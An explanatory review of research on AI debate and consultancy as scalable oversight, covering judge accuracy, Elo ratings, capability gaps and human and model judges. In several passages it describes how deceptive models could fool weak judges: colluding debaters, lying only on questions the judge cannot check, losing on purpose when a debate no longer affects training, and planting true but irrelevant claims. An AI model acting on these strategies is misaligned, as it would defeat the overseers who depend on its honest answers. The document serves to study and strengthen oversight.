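The ratings use Khan and colleagues' formula, but with 500 in place of 400. A 100-point lead therefore predicts a win rate of 61% here and 64% in the earlier study, so readers can't compare the two sets of ratings directly.

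Each debater again received separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. All five were more persuasive when defending correct answers, most clearly on the tasks without hidden text. This is good news for debate, since it was not obvious that correct answers would be easier to defend when both sides can say anything and no program checks their quotations.

Stronger debaters also led to more accurate judgments, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. On the tasks with hidden text, accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, and the advantage of the correct side grew slightly. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy changed little, and the advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed because a judge depends more on the debaters when it can't see the text. They conclude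 that the earlier finding may not carry over reliably from QuALITY to other tasks.

Choosing the best of four arguments seems to have raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. The team calls this a mildly negative sign, because best-of-N is meant to preview the effects of training. But four is a small number, and Khan and colleagues had chosen from as many as 16, using the same model to select arguments and to judge the debate.

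Two features of the analysis limit what it shows about supervision. First, the main judge was at least as capable as every debater, so the results mostly show what happens as debaters catch up with the judge. Ratings from the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro were broadly similar, although it rated Gemma higher. Second, both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models favor arguments from their own family. If so, a debater's rating depends partly on which model is judging.

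### Why assigned sides make consultancy look bad

A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time doesn't represent an AI assistant well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using AI systems are often in something like a consultancy, since they hear one model's answer and decide whether to accept it. But the model normally gives the answer it thinks best, and that answer is often right.

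The effect on accuracy can be very large. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and w the rate when it is wrong. With assigned sides, half of the answers are wrong, so

assigned accuracy = (a + (1 − w))/2 = 1/2 + (a − w)/2

If the consultant chooses its own side and is right in a share c of cases, then

open accuracy = ca + (1 − c)(1 − w)

A judge who always believes the consultant has a = w = 1. Its accuracy is 50% with assigned sides and c with open consultancy, where c is the share of questions on which the consultant chooses the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. On the text tasks without hidden text, this judge's accuracy would therefore rise from 50% to 84% only because the consultant was no longer told to argue for wrong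 answers.

Kenton and colleagues accept that this probably makes assigned consultancy a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions later work that also criticizes the baseline and proposes measuring how strongly a protocol rewards telling the truth over deceiving.

Assigned consultancy still has some use for that purpose, because its formula contains the difference a − w, measured on the same questions. An accuracy of 60% means that the judge accepts the correct answer 20 percentage points more often than the wrong one, so a consultant would win approval more often by arguing for the truth. At 50%, arguing for the truth would give it no advantage. Assigned consultancy is therefore a fair measure of how much approval a dishonest assistant would lose by lying, though it poorly predicts how well people will do with an ordinary one.

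### Letting the model choose

Fabien Roger proposed the alternative in *Open consultancy*. He argued that developers can let a model choose its own side, even if it might be scheming, as long as they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This relies on judges finding true answers more convincing than false ones.

Khan, the first author of the best-of-N study, doubted that they would. He said he could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one would accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and can believe only one. Roger agreed that with very capable AIs, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate, because it often matters how arguments respond to each other. But he thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

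Kenton and colleagues' results support both of them to some extent. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they accepted wrong choices much less often, but also right choices slightly less often, because the opponent sometimes persuaded them to reject a correct answer.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this advantage. On the tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the best judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better in open consultancy. This is because right choices are much more common than wrong ones. If c is the share of choices that are right, open debate is more accurate only when the drop in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong choices is more than c/(1 − c) times the drop for right ones.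 This ratio is about 7 when the consultant is right 88% of the time, about 5 at 84%, and about 2.4 at 71%. So a protocol can be far better at catching mistakes and still have lower overall accuracy, particularly when the model makes few mistakes.

An invented example shows why this matters for training. Suppose the model is right about 84 questions in 100.

| Invented rates | Open consultancy | Open debate |
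|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right choice | 95% | 85% |
| Judge accepts a wrong choice | 95% | 40% |
| Judge accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions | 15 | 6 |

The judges are equally accurate, but the consultancy judge rewards right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the model can't learn from that judge's approval which of its answers were mistakes. Approval in the debate does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn, based on their own results, that consultancy with a weak judge could amplify a model's existing errors.

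Despite the protocols' names, no model chose a side before arguing. The team reused its earlier transcripts. It asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, treated the reply as the model's choice, and kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched that choice. The open debates are the ordinary debates with one side relabeled as the protagonist. The models had the same instructions as before, so the results can't show whether they argue differently when they believe what they are saying.

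In open consultancy, judges may fail to tell right choices from wrong ones partly because the questions are difficult, and not only because they hear one side. A model tends to choose wrongly on difficult questions, which are presumably difficult for the judge too. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. When the consultant was right, accuracy was similar in both. However, judges in open debate faced the same difficult questions and still caught far more of the errors.

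In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a commenter named Roger noticed that weak judges would have done better by trusting the consultant. This led the team to find a bug in its code, which had used the weak judge's own answer as the consultant's choice. Fixing the bug raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy above their accuracy in open debate, to roughly the accuracy of the consultant's own answers.

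Roger also said that he sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and had never meant it as a way to catch the model's mistakes. Knowing what the model believes is useful when it is more often right than its supervisors. For that purpose, developers could ignore the judge after training and accept the model's choice. Kenton's team replied that it cared about the judge's verdict because the verdict would be the feedback in training. Accepting the model's choice fails when the model is honestly mistaken or has learned to mislead, which is also when an opponent is most valuable.

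In open debate, the opponent has to argue against the protagonist even when the protagonist is right, which is most of the time. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their side freely, even if they agree, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

### What prompted debaters can show

This study is the first in this line of work to test several judges that were clearly less capable than the debaters on tasks where judges and debaters could see the same information. It provides much less evidence about adversarial play, because the debaters were prompted rather than trained, and the only pressure to win came from a choice of four arguments. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the models' honesty training may have handicapped whichever side had to lie, so Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

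In theory, debate guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have finished learning from the judge's verdicts. Until then, the judge's accuracy depends on how well each side happens to argue. The correct side's higher Elo ratings could therefore be partly due to these models' previous training.

The disappointing results are also provisional. Extra rounds made no difference, but untrained debaters may not know how to use them. Training might teach them to hold back a refutation until it is most effective. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from a team that again included Kenton, later trained debaters with a weak judge.

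The judge's own errors are harder to dismiss in this way. If the judge decides wrongly even after a debater has pointed out the exact flaw, training the debaters may not help, because the dishonest debater improves too. Whether debate helps then depends on how much of an argument the judge can follow. The four judges here are too few and too different from one another to show how that changes as the gap between judge and debaters widens.

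## How judge accuracy changes as the capability gap grows

A capability gap can widen because the debaters get stronger or because the judge gets weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately by having each of 13 language models judge debates by every model in the set, including itself.

The setup followed the assigned-side debates in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, except that the debaters took turns. The questions came from four of the same tests, QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, with only 20 from each.

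### Separate ratings for judging and debating

Here the judge competes against the debaters and wins by picking the correct answer, whereas in the earlier Elo analyses the debaters competed against each other. Each model has one rating for judging and another for debating. The judge's expected accuracy follows from the difference between its judging rating and the debaters' debating rating, by the same formula Khan and colleagues used.

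Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, g. They took g from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This is a rough measure, since people may vote for a model because they like its style.

The curve they fitted has a flat part, a slope and another flat part:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
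- E(g) = E₂ if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to do the task, so small improvements don't raise its rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points to the model's rating. Above g₂, the model already does the task as well as possible. When the data showed no flat part, the team used a simpler curve, such as a straight line.

On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but their debating ratings stayed about the same. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ judging and debating ratings were both mostly flat. Debating ratings would stay flat if the honest debater and the liar improved equally, because their improvements would cancel out. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, a result more favorable to debate.

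If the debating line is flat, accuracy depends on the judge's capability, not on how far ahead the debaters are. Suppose a judge starts at 50% accuracy and gains half a rating point for each point of general capability. Making the judge 200 points more capable would raise its accuracy to 64%, while making the debaters 200 points more capable would not affect it. This would be good for debate, because developers could keep using the same judge as their models improved.

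### The estimate for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work in a chain. A trusted model judges debates between somewhat stronger models. If that succeeds, the stronger models become the trusted judges of still stronger ones, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The team calculated this for chains of one to 20 steps and kept the best result.

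The estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, and was 51.7% at a total gap of 400 points. That is barely above the 50% accuracy a judge would get by guessing in a single debate. The 51.7% is an estimate, not a measured accuracy at that gap. A chain of two steps with 72% accuracy at each would have about the same chance of success.

The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no judge in the experiment faced debaters more than 274 points ahead of it. The 400-point estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data without levelling off. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the debaters were only prompted to be deceptive and were not trained to win.

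The estimate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, but leave this out of their analysis. In a zero-sum game, a debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to help its opponent. Two copies of a model with some other goal might cooperate, and a much less capable judge would presumably find this harder to notice.

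### How accuracy can rise without any oversight

Judge accuracy can also improve as the gap widens even when the judge does no supervising. In open consultancy, a judge who always believes the model is exactly as accurate as the model, so the judge's accuracy rises whenever the model's does. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this protocol OpenTrust. In the paper's test on a sample of school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look better than most debates with a weak judge.

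To avoid this problem, they measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Let p_T be the judge's probability for the model's answer when the model defends the correct one, and p_F the probability when it defends the wrong one. The agent score difference is

ASD = ln p_T − ln p_F

Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both an honest model and a lying one with probability 1, so the difference is zero and the model has no incentive to be honest. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. This measure is similar to comparing acceptance rates in assigned consultancy, but it also accounts for the judge's confidence.

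In a debate between identical models that write at the same time, the judge reads one transcript containing both cases. If the judge gives the correct answer 80%, the wrong one gets 20%, and the difference in log probability is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In these debates, the metric therefore contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the correct answer. It is more useful for comparing debate with other protocols. A judge who gives the correct answer 70% without any help produces a difference of about 0.85, so a protocol that scores below that has made honesty less rewarding.

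Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the benchmark on 100 school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge had no calculator, so some debaters had better tools than the judge. The team based its scores on squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero.

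Debate rewarded honesty more than any other protocol in the test, and the reward was greater with more persuasive debaters. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide alone, and a single argument with no questions from the judge did no better. The team suspects that talking to a consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. The test is only a demonstration because it used one judge and five versions of the debater on easy math. The metric also assumes that models can lie well when told to, and the NYU researchers who tried debates about code had already found that some couldn't.

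### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal gave the judge a task closer to what training would require. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic from the same model then agrees or disagrees and explains why. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison protocol, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

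The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Nobody told any model to defend a wrong answer, so any falsehoods were either honest mistakes or unprompted dishonesty.

The team scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves every solution can have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and R is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" verdicts and zero for "incorrect" ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

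| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
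| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the judges' correct verdicts. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, which the team considers the more reliable figure. The gains on the three successful pairs therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

A wider gap in problem-solving skill doesn't explain the results. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate is 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3-4B's, but debate didn't help that pair. It did help the pair of larger Qwen models, whose solve rates are only about 9 points apart.

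Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had almost no advantage. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. The weaker judges often just summarized the critic's argument and did less checking of their own when a critic was present.

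*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each outcome. In one task, a program had to build a tree with n points in which the sizes of all subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed solution rejected only values of s below n. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a sum of 3. The judge worked out the limit itself, traced this case through the code and rejected the solution. Without the critic, the judge had rechecked the examples in the problem and approved it.

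In the other task, the critic correctly said that the code failed for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the code didn't contain, and then confidently rejected the critic's objection. As with Gemini's logical errors on PrOntoQA, the flaw was in the transcript but the judge didn't use it.

Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions held for every successful pair and neither held for any unsuccessful one, so the experiment can't show which matters. The successful pairs also had the most capable models in the test, and general capability might explain both the checking and the gains.

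On the successful pairs, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't provide the same benefit as the critic. It made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

Because the critics could choose their side, some of the benefit came from critics agreeing with a solution. On its own, Opus 4.5 approved too few correct solutions. The critic's opening alone raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 percentage points, but also raised its approval of wrong ones by 8.5 points. In all three successful pairs, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. This works well if the critic is honest, but the experiment doesn't show what these judges would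 do with a critic trying to win approval for a wrong solution.

### The same arguments before different judges

Elasky and colleagues also narrowed the gap directly by giving the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge. This judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, instead of Qwen3.5-35B. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.84 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge did better without a critic.

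A wider capability gap can make debate look more useful without making the final verdicts more accurate. In this experiment, the critic largely made up for the judge's weakness, but in the experiment by Engels and colleagues, weaker judges were less accurate. One possible reason is that those debates always included someone defending a wrong answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares more judges in debates where one side is assigned to lie. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. No text was hidden from the judges, who chose an answer before the debate and again afterwards.

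| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, became less accurate and ended slightly below chance. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. People improved, although they started with much lower accuracy than Gemma, partly because the experimenters made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Knowing less than the debaters may be less harmful than being unable to weigh their arguments, but both count as a capability gap, and the models' scores on general tests don't separate the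 two.

If the judge is very weak, a protocol that relies less on its verdict could do better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models with different answers look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate.

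Jiang and colleagues' theory explains why the judge's ability matters. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two models still disagree. For a judge with no ability, q is 50%. In ordinary debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is about q. Suppose that in the collaborative protocol the models agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and still disagree 30% of the time. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3q. Compared with debate, the collaborative protocol then raises accuracy from about 50% to 65% for a judge with no ability, but lowers it from about 90% to 77% for a judge with q at 90%. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer, and a judge who trusts agreement would accept it.

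### Better criticism and better deception

More capable debaters can find flaws that a weaker model would miss, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. Which effect is larger depends on whether the judge can still check the criticism. Let c be the chance that the critic finds the flaw in a wrong answer, v the chance that the judge can verify the criticism, and b the chance that the judge rejects the answer without a criticism it can verify. The judge then catches the error with probability

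cv + (1 − cv)b

The numbers below are invented, but they show how a wider gap could help at first and then do harm.

| Gap between debaters and judge | Critic finds flaw (c) | Judge can verify it (v) | Judge rejects answer anyway (b) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Larger | 90% | 90% | 30% | 87% |
| Very large | 95% | 50% | 10% | 53% |

Debate is supposed to keep v high, however capable the debaters become, by narrowing the dispute to something small. It did this in the tree problem, where the judge had to check only one limit and one short example. On the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges often failed to check claims even when the debaters were only moderately more capable. The formula also leaves out critics who attack correct answers, and better deception would make their false objections more convincing too.

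A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 found that letting the judge check a few facts can make it less accurate. An honest and a dishonest copy of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional worlds three times. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It hadn't read the descriptions of the worlds, but it could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the descriptions supported particular claims.

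| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

When the larger judge made a mistake after a check, it was usually because the fact checker had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's whole argument. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but this test covered only 39 debates.

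The experiment used only one debater model and two judges, and some of the harm came from the fact checker's errors. The dishonest debater also seems weak, since it almost never fooled the larger judge, even when that judge couldn't check anything. A better liar might include true but irrelevant claims for the judge to confirm.

Most of these judges and debaters are language models with similar training. Kenton and colleagues, who later trained debaters with a weaker judge, warn that supervision could fail in different ways when people oversee AI far more capable than themselves.

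## Debaters' own beliefs and judges' prior beliefs

To lie, a speaker must say something false and believe that it is false. In most debate experiments, the experimenters assign one debater a wrong answer but rarely check what that debater believes. If it believes the wrong answer, it isn't lying, and the opponent defending the correct answer may be arguing against its own belief.

Debaters arguing for the wrong answer probably believe it quite often. In the NYU training experiment, the debater would have picked the wrong answer on about a third of the questions. Judges were less accurate on those questions, perhaps because the debater on the wrong side was arguing for what it believed, though those questions were also harder.

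In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model argues better for its own beliefs. They used questions with no agreed answer and measured each model's opinion before the debates.

### Measuring a model's beliefs

The team started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the team treated each model's most common answer as its belief. It then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

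To check how consistent the answers were, the team calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a model's replies in category i, where the three categories are the two possible answers and a refusal to choose. H is zero if the model always gives the same reply, and log 3, or about 1.10, if it gives all three equally often. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, so they almost always gave the same reply.

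However, Carro and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is weak evidence of belief. A model trained to give a certain reply to moral questions would also give it every time. In this study, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives when it is not asked to win a debate.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

For each question, the team also wrote a description of a judge who would disagree with the model. If the model put duty above revenge, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The team gave the model this description, told it to persuade that judge, and let it choose which side to defend. All four models chose the side that contradicted their own beliefs far more often than they did without a description (p < 0.0001).

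A model that picks a side in order to win reveals what it expects the judge to accept. This is a problem for using open consultancy to find out what a model believes, as Roger suggested. Kenton and colleagues avoided it by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro each question without mentioning a judge.

The debaters' prompts described a vindictive judge, but the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to be objective. The debaters may therefore have written for an audience quite unlike the one they had.

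### Persuasive arguments and well-made arguments

In the main comparison, every pair of models debated every question for three rounds, and each model argued both sides. Carro and colleagues calculated one Elo rating for each model when it argued for its own belief and another when it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings and won more consultancies when they argued for what they believed.

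The team then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 preferred the arguments against the debater's belief for their relevance, clarity and evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The debaters therefore won more often when arguing for their beliefs despite making arguments that GPT-5 judged worse.

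Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which can seem higher in quality, but they don't know whether this applies to models. Another possibility is that GPT-5 was rating single arguments, while the judge had to choose an answer. A good argument can still lose if the judge disagrees with the answer it supports.

The judge's own opinions probably decided many of these debates. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge gave the same answer 84.5% of the time on average. Suppose it picks the answer it already favors in 85% of debates, however well anyone argues, and a debater shares its opinion on 80% of questions. When the debater argues for its own belief, it wins

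0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

or 71% of debates, and when it argues against its belief, it wins only 29%. The 80% is invented, but models with similar training probably do agree on many moral questions, such as whether to cheat in an online exam. A large part of the advantage could therefore come from the judge agreeing with the debaters. Looking only at questions on which the judge and the debater disagree would be a better test.

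### Two explanations for the advantage

Carro and colleagues think their results support the central claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, debate naturally favors a debater that believes what it says, and training models to debate would reward sincerity.

The other explanation is that a debater assigned to lie is a poor proxy for one that lies without being told to. Khan and colleagues had already warned that these models' honesty training may make them worse at defending claims they don't believe.

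In an ordinary debate experiment, the two explanations predict the same result. Let D be the correct side's advantage in Elo points, and split it into two parts:

D = T + R

An honest debater's advantage over an assigned liar comes partly from the truth itself, such as better evidence, and partly from the liar's reluctance or lack of practice. Experiments with assigned liars measure only the total advantage. If that total is 200 points, the judge is right about 76% of the time. But if 120 of those points come from the liar's reluctance or lack of practice, a willing liar would face a gap of only 80 points, and the judge would be right about 61% of the time.

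Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed right answer, so T should be close to zero. The advantage they found must come from something else, such as R or a judge that shares the debaters' opinions. Their result therefore fits the weak-liar explanation better than a natural advantage for truth. Models may still be more persuasive when they are sincere, but a sincere model can be mistaken, and the judge needs the correct answer.

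The quality ratings are evidence against the simplest version of the weak-liar explanation, in which models put less effort into arguments they disagree with. If anything, GPT-5's ratings suggest that models put more effort into those arguments.

### What an assigned liar leaves out

Self-play can make an assigned liar more skilled, but even one that argued perfectly would differ from a model with learned dishonesty.

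A debater assigned to lie can't choose which questions to lie on. Suppose a judge catches 90% of lies on 99 questions but always falls for the lie on the hundredth. With assigned sides, the judge's accuracy would be about 89%, but a model that chose when to lie could tell the truth on the first 99 questions, lie only on the last, and never be caught. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges a similar limitation, since its debaters also argued for fixed statements and its results concern average cases, not the worst ones.

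In self-play, a debater's opponent is a copy of the same model. If the model had the goal of making the false answer win, the copy defending the true answer would share that goal and could leave out the quotation that would settle the question. Training discourages this because a debater that loses on purpose gets a lower reward. However, a model that could detect when a debate no longer affected its training could start losing on purpose.

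In other ways, an assigned liar may be more dangerous than a real one, because it can lie boldly, while a model hiding its aims may avoid lies that could expose them. Judge accuracy against an assigned liar could therefore be higher or lower than against a model that has learned to deceive.

Researchers can also prompt a model to mislead during training, but then the dishonesty comes from the prompt. To test learned dishonesty, they would have to train a model until it misled people without being told to, then see whether debate exposed the deception. None of the experiments described so far did this.

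### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In most of the reading experiments, the judge knew nothing about the story and had no reason to favor either answer. People who supervise AI on medicine or public policy will often already have opinions, and some of those will be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Experts had checked all 121 claims against scientific papers. Using reference sources, GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one assigned side in 448 consultancies. The judges could ask questions and gave an answer before and after each session.

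| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues report that debate led by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The separate figures for mainstream and skeptical judges are for the COVID-19 claims, where debate led by 10 points overall.

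Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and the skeptics more accurate. According to the published counts, when the consultant argued for a wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up accepting it in 71% of sessions and skeptics in 53%. When the consultant was right, the rates were 86% and 82%. The skeptics seem to have been more suspicious of a single AI adviser, which helped them when it was wrong. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13 after allowing for repeated judgments by the same person).

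Skeptical judges started out about as accurate as mainstream judges, so holding skeptical views didn't mean being wrong. A better test of how mistaken judges respond is to look at those who were initially wrong and at least 70% confident. A third of them switched to the correct answer after a debate and 42% did after a consultancy, which isn't a significant difference. Debate more clearly helped judges keep correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

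### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from a team again led by Carro, used topics that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example on whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded some research and gave up. After a debate or consultancy, they answered again.

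The team recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507, but the main result comes from only 92 of them.

| Protocol | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The p-values include a correction for the number of tests. The p-value for the related question compares final accuracy with guessing, because participants answered a different question at the start.

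In the first experiment, 19 people went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. Debate probably helped. If both groups had switched at the same rate, accuracy would still have risen, because more people started out wrong than right, but the 23 changes would have split about 13 to 10.

Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. With only 45 people in this group, the change isn't statistically significant by itself.

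The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it appears in the table. The consultancy group started 10 points higher, and the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are too close to distinguish with samples of this size. Consultancy did raise people's average confidence, from 57% to 73%, without making them more accurate.

Combining judges raised the final accuracy further. When the researchers put judges into groups of three afterwards and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

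### Giving model judges a false belief

Most of the model judges in the same study could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had few mistakes to correct. To create mistaken judges, the team put a true or false general belief in the judge's prompt. This has the same weakness as assigning a debater to lie, because the model may only be playing a role. The prompt also told the judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. The result therefore depends partly on which instruction the model follows more closely.

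| Judge | Given a true belief | Given a false belief | Overall | Significant overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% | No |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% | Yes (p = 0.022) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

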